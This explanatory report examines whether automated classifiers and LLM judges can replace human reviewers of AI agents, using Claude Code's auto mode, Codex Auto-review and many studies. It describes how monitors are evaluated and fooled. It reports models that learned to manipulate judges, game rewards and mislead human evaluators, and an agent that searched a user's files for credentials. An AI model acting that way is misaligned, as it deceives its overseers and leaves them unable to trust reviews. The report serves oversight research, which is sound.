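| Deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 128 | 81% |

The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports on an independent stress test where many of the risky changes were file edits that never went to the classifier. The other tests also used different versions of the classifier and different kinds of danger, so readers can't use the table to rank the sources by difficulty. The table does show that a miss rate means little without a description of the cases.

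**Incident logs** contain real mistakes, but only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If the classifier overlooks the same dangers as employees, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. The log also can't be used to measure the human miss rate, because people had already caught many of the cases. Drug regulators have a similar problem with doctors' and patients' voluntary reports of side effects, and their guidance advises against calculating frequencies from them.

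The log also gains fewer cases once the automated reviewer starts working alone, because people no longer review each action and refuse the dangerous ones. Developers should therefore collect cases and measure the human baseline before they switch.

Planted cases allow a fair comparison between people and the automated reviewer, but they may be more obvious than real mistakes. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined on real actions were subtler. In those, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

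Synthetic cases are easy to produce by the thousand. The interval around the 5.7% miss rate is narrow, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but it describes the generated cases, not what agents do in real work. Generating another 10,000 cases would narrow the interval further but wouldn't make it more relevant to real work. Anthropic itself warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

**Oversampling** means checking a larger share of the real traffic that seems risky than of the rest. Suppose a reviewer approves a million actions, of which 20,000 delete files or send data outside the company. Experts check 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 980,000. They find 20 dangerous actions in the risky sample, which implies that the reviewer missed about 200 among all 20,000 risky actions. A uniform sample of 4,000 would probably have found at most one of those 200.

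Weighting each group by its real size removes the bias from oversampling. But even if the experts find no misses in the ordinary group, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is still 0.15%, or 1,470 misses. Oversampling gives a good estimate for the actions that developers already suspect but leaves a lot of uncertainty about the rest.

### When fewer misses mean more harm

A reviewer with a lower miss rate can still allow more harm. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. The damage from 950 of them would take an hour each to repair, and the damage from the other 50 would take 500 hours each.

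| | Minor misses (of 950) | Severe misses (of 50) | Miss rate | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 190 | 2 | 19.2% | 1,190 hours |
| Classifier | 38 | 10 | 4.8% | 5,038 hours |

The classifier misses a quarter as many actions as the human reviewers but causes more than four times as much repair work. It would be the better choice if a severe miss took less than 19 times as much work to repair as a minor one. Developers therefore need to publish misses by severity, so that readers who disagree with the severity weights can apply their own. They also need plenty of severe cases, because this comparison depends almost entirely on 12 severe misses out of 240.

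Anthropic has published one comparison of manual and automated approval by severity of harm. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 (easily reversible actions) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for scored at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated approval. Anthropic reports that the rate was lower with automated approval at every severity level it tested.

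These are shares of flagged sessions, though, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common with automated approval. The scores also shouldn't be averaged, because a session scored 10 may do thousands of times as much damage as one scored 5.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so it gives the same result for a reviewer that nearly failed many times as for one that never came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near-failures. They measure the probability that a model will produce a harmful output for each query, even if it usually refuses. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

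The method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds with probability 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the exponent keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 will succeed 1% of the time (10<sup>−2</sup>), and the riskiest in 100,000 will succeed 10% of the time (10<sup>−1</sup>). A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but could still forecast the higher risk at larger scales.

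Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they forecast the risk of misuse in 90,000 queries from only 900, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. For one kind of misuse forecast, across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A tenfold error is large, but a forecast with that accuracy is still enough to distinguish a failure expected tomorrow from one expected in several years.

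The experiments covered models that gave dangerous instructions or chose harmful actions, not reviewers that approved those instructions or actions. The method could suit a reviewer that answers with a single word, as the first stage of Anthropic's classifier does, because the developer can often read the probability of each answer directly. The developer could then see which dangerous actions the reviewer came closest to approving. But Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so a forecast made from clumsy attacks could badly underestimate the risk from skilled ones.

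### Checking a sample after the switch

After the switch, people can keep rating a small share of the cases. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which a model rates everything and people rate a randomly chosen part. Instead of using the human ratings once to approve the model and then discarding them, Kim uses them to correct its results. If the model rates N items and each has the same known probability π of a human check, the estimated average is

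(1/N) × [sum of all model ratings + (1/π) × sum of (human rating − model rating) for the checked items]

Suppose a model judge flags 300 of 10,000 chatbot replies as harmful, and people check a random 500, so π, the share checked, is 0.05. In that sample, the judge missed eight harmful replies and wrongly flagged three harmless ones. The correction is (8 − 3)/0.05, or 100 replies, which raises the estimate from 300 to 400, or 4% of all replies. The 95% interval extends about 1.3 points either way, compared with 1.7 points if the developer used only the 500 human ratings.

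Even a good judge's raw rate needs the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is biased, and that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, its raw rate will be 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. If more than a third of replies were harmful, its raw rate would be too low.

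Kim also calculates how many human ratings the design needs. Let n* be the number that would be enough without a model, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. The required number is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 model ratings reduce the human ratings needed to 65. Adding more model ratings can't bring that number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, so they can't fully replace human ratings.

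Checking more of the cases where the model predicts human ratings poorly also helps. In Kim's example, a model rates 500 cases of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The most efficient design uses 33 human ratings for the first kind and 61 for the second, or 94 in all. By the same formula, sampling both kinds equally would take 101. The reduction is modest, and the largest Kim found was 12.9%.

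The design treats human ratings as correct, which is a serious problem if the raters miss most of the dangers, as Anthropic's testers did. Correcting a classifier towards their ratings would make far fewer commands look dangerous. The raters should have more time and information than ordinary users, and the developer should plant test cases in their workload too.

### How much human labelling a model can save

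*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this correction. It also adds the average difference between human and model ratings to the average model rating, and its confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction, so the human ratings must be held out.

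Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with uniform random sampling and yes-or-no ratings, no unbiased method can use a judge to cut the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's ratings and the correct ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct ratings at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

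For rare harms, this condition is easy to meet. Suppose an agent acts safely 99.9% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its dangerous actions while wrongly blocking 1% of the safe ones. The reviewer is right 99% of the time, which is less often than the agent acts safely. In this case ρ² is 0.06, so the reviewer's verdicts would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 6%.

In a million actions, the reviewer would block about 10,800, including 800 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. People could easily measure its false alarms by checking the blocked actions. But the 200 misses would be scattered among 989,000 approved actions. If people sampled those uniformly, they would have to check about 5,000 for each miss they found, and nearly 80,000 to estimate the number of misses to within 50%. Oversampling risky actions could reduce these numbers, but only if the misses are concentrated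 where the developer expects them.

Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can still save more than half the labels if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if the model being judged is much weaker than the judge. In their main experiments with yes-or-no ratings, the possible savings exceeded half only when leading models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Kim's example with an R² of 0.7 therefore describes a favourable case, and a developer should not assume it will apply to a new, stronger agent.

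### When to test again

A developer should repeat the tests whenever the reviewer, the reviewed model or the traffic changes enough to make the old cases unrepresentative.

| Change | Examples | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | New model, prompt, blocking threshold or information | All planted and real cases, including those the old version caught |
| The reviewed model | New agent, more training, new tools | Human checks of the new agent's actions, with extra checks on risky ones |
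| The traffic | New users, languages or connected services | Random and oversampled checks of the new traffic, with a new human baseline |
| The rules | A new definition of what is dangerous | Human labels for the old cases, then both reviewers' error rates |

An upgrade to the reviewer can create new misses even if it improves average performance. After Apollo Research shared successful attacks with Anthropic, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company that retested only the old misses would not find the new ones.

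A newer or larger judge is not always better. When Yang and colleagues replaced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one set of comparisons but went from 78% to 77% on another. Automated reviewers can also change during a study. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published a comparison with the old one, and that this could change the results.

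Changes to the reviewed model are easier to overlook because the reviewer stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues' *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) examines this problem for judges that are trained on a fixed set of answers and later have to judge answers from newer models and answers to unfamiliar questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that applying one correction to several models can exaggerate the differences between them. A correction measured on last year's agent may therefore be wrong for this year's, even if both agents do the same work.

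Nobody decides to make some changes, such as a gradual shift in what users ask for. Regular human checks can detect these if the developer decides in advance what result will trigger a full test. For example, a company might retest if the corrected rate of dangerous approvals doubles, or after any single miss above a chosen severity. It should also count the checks behind each month's figure, since finding no misses in 300 checks is compatible with a rate of one miss per 100 approvals.

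## Does the match survive when the reviewed system adapts to its reviewer?

Most tests of an automated reviewer treat the reviewed system as fixed, but in use that system often changes in response to the reviewer's verdicts. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to score well with a model judge, or release whichever version the judge grades highest. An attacker may reword a malicious instruction until an approval classifier lets it through. A reviewer that matched human reviewers before such changes may not match them afterwards.

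Imagine a judge that is right about every answer except those with an invented statistic, which it always accepts. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain one, the judge is 98% accurate. But training makes whatever scores well more common, and inventing a statistic is easier than finding a real one. If half the answers end up with invented statistics, the same judge is only 50% accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that optimisation favours the cases where the judge's scores don't match what the task requires, because high scores are easiest to get there. The chatbot will find the judge's weakness by trial and error, without needing any information about it.

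### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the results.

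The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The gain in true score followed one of two formulas:

- d(α − βd) when the reward model picked the best of many answers
- d(α − β ln d) when it guided reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula based on experiments that picked the best of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

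Random noise alone would not produce this fall. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each rise in the score would bring a proportional rise in expected quality:

expected rise in quality = rise in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

The fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow progress but can't reverse it. The reversal suggests that the reward models also made systematic errors, which training exploited.

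Larger reward models reached higher peaks. Penalising the language model for drifting had the same effect as stopping early, and stopping early helps only if the developer knows where the peak is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit formula for the effect of preference dataset size. A developer therefore can't use that study to calculate how much training a given set of labels will support.

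### Training against model judges

The same problem appears in recent experiments with language models as judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge didn't see the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure real accuracy. As training continued, the rewards rose while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the trained model's accuracy fell from its peak.

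Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers, and accuracy stayed near its peak for longer. The model also learned to argue against its own solutions, and the judge read this criticism before deciding. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit on its criticism, it won on almost every problem.

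*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of a small model and a judge on school maths problems. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that score above a fixed cutoff, set so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
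|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

Every judge became much easier to fool. Three started with miss rates of 27% or 28% and ended between 76% and 89%, so a test before training would not have distinguished between them. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a small mistake, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

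Wang also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 points, more than training with any judge did. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, staying at about 32% accuracy, so its flat accuracy under the best judge isn't evidence against that judge. But its collapse under the weakest judges is evidence against them, because its accuracy didn't collapse with correct rewards.

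Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang's results suggest that the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also matters, whatever the gap between the two models. Judges that were better at this were fooled less in the end, but 12 pairings were too few to show whether their ability or the gap explained the difference.

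### A small gap in agreement can become a large one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge for training models to answer medical and science questions, with each judge checking answers against a list of criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%. The panel members had agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

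At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend. A nine-point difference in agreement before training therefore greatly understated how much better the strong judge would work for training.

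Even the strong judge could only reward what was on the list of criteria. When other judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, where training raised a coverage score by five points and lowered an appropriateness score by 28.

Agreement measured before training can also fail to identify the better judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Two of them matched it equally well on held-out answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. The larger judge then gave low scores to models trained with one of them and high scores to models trained with the other.

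The high marks were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of the highly rated models and found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's "creative writing" to a baseline's about 90% of the time. As a result, an 8-billion-parameter model ranked above Gemini 2.5 on a public benchmark.

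This weakens the common safeguard of having a second judge from another company mark the same answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why a widening gap between the two judges' scores is a useful warning. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount raises all its scores equally, which can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The absence of a gap is much less informative, because the model may have learned to fool both judges.

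### When reviewer and reviewed make the same mistakes

Two judges with equal miss rates can miss different errors, as Ana and Ben did, and a chatbot may make mostly the kind that one of them misses. In a hypothetical example, testers give each judge 100 arithmetic slips and 100 invented sources. The chatbot they will review rarely gets its arithmetic wrong, so 100 of its next 1,000 errors are arithmetic slips and 900 are invented sources.

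| | Slips missed in the test | Invented sources missed in the test | Miss rate in the test | Chatbot's errors missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 18 | 2 | 10% | 36 |
| Judge B | 2 | 18 | 10% | 164 |

Judge B misses more than four times as many of this chatbot's errors. Training the chatbot against Judge B would probably make this worse, since it would reward the invented sources that Judge B missed.

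A judge that resembles the model it reviews is likely to be in Judge B's position. Without an answer key, it has to rely on its own knowledge, so it may accept false claims it would have made itself. Models' bias towards their own answers is called self-preference, and it may have affected OpenAI's GDPval grader. Developers often try to avoid it by using a different model as the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this precaution isn't enough. They measure how similar two models are with CAPA, a statistic that builds on the error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues. Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, whereas CAPA counts only identical answers and can use the probability each model gives to every option. CAPA corrects for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

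For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option. Chance agreement is the rate expected if they err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct solutions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate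 on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, and the models are now old. The same study found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. But similarity isn't the only thing that matters, since the judge that held up best in Wang's experiments came from the same family as the models it trained.

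Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula for repeated runs, those ten provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, though its data can't rule out that some of these were cases where the human labels were questionable.

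### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives newer evidence from ICLR, a large AI conference. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The researchers then had language models rewrite 60 papers without any new experiments, for about $0.25 each. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

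Baumann and colleagues argue that shared errors make AI reviewers riskier than equally fallible people. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a rewriting method that works on one copy of a model can work on every copy. This is a good reason not to replace a varied panel with several copies of the same model.

But the rewriting experiment tested only AI reviewers. People might also have given the rewritten papers higher scores, so the experiment can't show that human review is harder to game. The researchers also report that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did (0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That comparison is biased towards the human scores because the conference used them to make its decisions.

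### People can be misled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could spot a model's errors before and after it was trained to win human approval. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

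Training led people to approve more of the models' outputs but hardly made the outputs more accurate. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the rise was not due to less effort. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the remaining errors misled people far less often.

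For programs, the training reward came from an automated stand-in for the students, which approved any program that passed two simple tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people, so by the usual standard this crude reviewer nearly matched humans. Training on this reward produced programs that both the stand-in and the students wrongly approved, because the students also relied heavily on simple tests.

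Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so the models had found weaknesses that most evaluators shared. This complicates the argument that human errors cancel out. The models were small and the evaluators were short of time. Experts with more time might have done better, though many real reviewers are hurried too.

These human miss rates are not directly comparable with those of Wang's judges, because the tasks, models and training were different. They do show that a human baseline measured on ordinary outputs can also become out of date. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline in quality, but helps less each time.

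### A fair adversarial test

An adversarial probe is a case built to make the reviewer err. To show that an automated reviewer still matches people under attack, a developer has to put both under comparable pressure. For example, testers could start with an automated reviewer and human reviewers that have equal miss rates on ordinary bad cases, then develop attacks against each.

| Miss rate | Ordinary bad cases | Attacks developed against the machine | Attacks developed against people |
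|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Human reviewers | 10% | 15% | 55% |

People would seem four times as reliable as the machine if only the first set of attacks were used, and the machine would seem nearly three times as reliable as people if only the second were. The fairest comparison is between the 60% and the 55%, where each reviewer faces attacks designed for it, and it shows that both are vulnerable.

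The reviewer's developer should not have seen the attacks before the test. Outside testers can supply them, as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs did for Anthropic. Once the developer has used them to improve the reviewer, the next test needs new ones.

The test should include both fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed set lets testers give exactly the same cases to people, the current reviewer and later versions. In an adaptive test, the attacker repeatedly adjusts to the reviewer's verdicts, which is closer to what happens in training or with a determined opponent. Liu and colleagues had added rules to their larger judge's prompt to counter the manipulation they saw in a pilot study, but further training still produced a way to fool it, so a good score against known attacks would have given them false confidence.

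Testers should also report how many attempts they made, how much time and computing power they spent, what the attacker knew about the reviewer, and how the success rate grew with effort. If 1% of independent attempts succeed, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better.

Equal effort can mean an equal number of attempts to fool each reviewer or an equal budget for those attempts. An equal number of attempts shows which reviewer is inherently harder to fool, while an equal budget shows which is harder to fool in practice. An equal budget may favour people, because each attempt against a person takes up that person's time, while attempts against a program cost very little. The human reviewers should also work under their normal time limits.

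The test also needs good cases, to measure false alarms. When the pressure comes from training, the number of training runs matters more than the number of outputs. Of Wang's four runs with the best judge and the smaller model, one passed a set threshold for fooling the judge after 119 steps. The other three ended without passing it, two at step 150 and one at step 250. Thousands of outputs from one of those runs would have given a very precise estimate for that run but would have been a poor guide to the next.

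## How have companies backed replacing the person who approves an AI agent's actions?

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a single bad one could delete a database. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the approval classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Current versions start in auto mode unless the user chooses otherwise.

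OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands. By default, it needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as fetching a web page. A feature called Auto-review sends those requests to a separate agent instead of a person.

### How the replacements work

Auto mode sorts actions into three groups. It lets through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and those the user has specifically allowed. It also lets through edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. It sends everything else to the classifier.

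The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

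A block rarely ends the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries a safer approach, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto-review works similarly. In the batch of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, it refused seven of 720 requests, and Codex found another way in four of those seven cases.

Switching to auto mode changes which actions get reviewed as well as who reviews them. Manual mode requires approval for edits to project files, while auto mode allows them without review. But by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created standing permissions, often for any command that starts with a program such as Python, which can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, so the classifier reviews some commands that no person would have seen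 in manual mode. A test that gives people and the classifier the same commands doesn't measure either of these effects.

### Anthropic's modest claim in March

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it reported that the system missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks and 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Auto mode is meant to stop incidents like one in which an agent began searching the user's files for other credentials after its login failed.

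Anthropic was candid in publishing the 17% miss rate, which it calls "the honest number", beside the lower 5.7%. But the 52 cases were not fully held out, because Anthropic used them to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide what information the classifier should receive. The classifier might therefore miss more than 17% of new cases like these.

Anthropic's false-alarm rate is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures because the rate depends on which actions the developer counts. OpenAI's Auto-review refused seven actions, which is 1% of the 720 it reviewed but 0.07% of all 10,000. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its own 10,000 actions include those that skip the classifier. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it reviews.

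None of the three tests had a human baseline, but Anthropic hardly needed one for its claim, because it recommended auto mode mainly to people who had switched approval prompts off and so had no reviewer. It warned everyone else that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### A stronger claim in August

On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. By then it was claiming that auto mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. But only two of its published comparisons, an experiment with paid testers and an analysis of real sessions, include manual approval. The outside attack tests it also cites had no human reviewers.

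In the experiment, 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
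|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone, and would have required every user to keep answering prompts.

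Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, so they missed about five in six even when fresh. They refused about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of that drop. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, and the people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

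The software developer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic has not published how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, the 116 misses might all come from one or two commands that the classifier never classifies as dangerous, and the 89% catch rate would be a much less certain guide to how it handles new commands.

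### What the testers could not lose

The testers had no project of their own to protect. A tester who realises that a command would only delete everything in a practice environment may reasonably approve it, while a developer has a strong reason to stop if the same command would delete a year of work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made the testers more careful than usual, so the bias could go either way, but having nothing at stake probably affected their decisions.

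The testers also lacked an advantage that real users have over any classifier. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant. The classifier has to infer this from the user's messages, and its main weakness on real cases was judging what the user had agreed to. A planted command unrelated to the task removes that difficulty, because the user obviously didn't ask for it.

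The experiment didn't measure false alarms either, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, but its 0.4% false-alarm rate from March was measured on different actions with an earlier version. Anthropic has since made the classifier stricter about some actions and given it more information, and its August announcement gives no new false-alarm rate. Anthropic does report that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work. A count of blocks can't show that, because some of the blocks may have stopped legitimate work.

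An easy fix would have been to record what both the testers and the classifier did with the ordinary commands in the same sessions. A second group of testers, told to look for dangerous commands and given time to do so, would also have shown whether the classifier matches careful reviewers.

### How good is manual review?

Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This is a sensible baseline for choosing a default, because a default mostly affects average users. But how safely those users approve actions depends heavily on what the prompts show them.

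*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

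Better approval prompts can greatly reduce how many unsafe requests people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a prompt designed around consequences. The log and the consequences prompt contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the consequences prompt.

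Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's actions were necessary for their tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others saw only the actions that a model had not approved by itself.

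| | Person reviews every action | Model reviews first and asks about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

This study measures both kinds of error on the same tasks, which Anthropic's experiment did not. Yan declines to claim that the conditions were equivalent for necessary actions, because the study set no non-inferiority margin in advance.

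The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the overreaching actions it sent them. The loss of protection therefore came entirely from the people making the final decision, even though they had fewer prompts to review. Some of the overreaching actions were hardly dangerous, though. For example, more than 80% of participants in both groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach in the study because nobody had asked for the call.

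Across these three studies, people's miss rates ranged from 24% to 86%.

| People and prompt | Unsafe or overreaching actions approved |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with one planted command each | 86% |
| Conventional prompt | 55% |
| Non-developers reviewing every action | 40% |
| Prompt designed around consequences | 24% |

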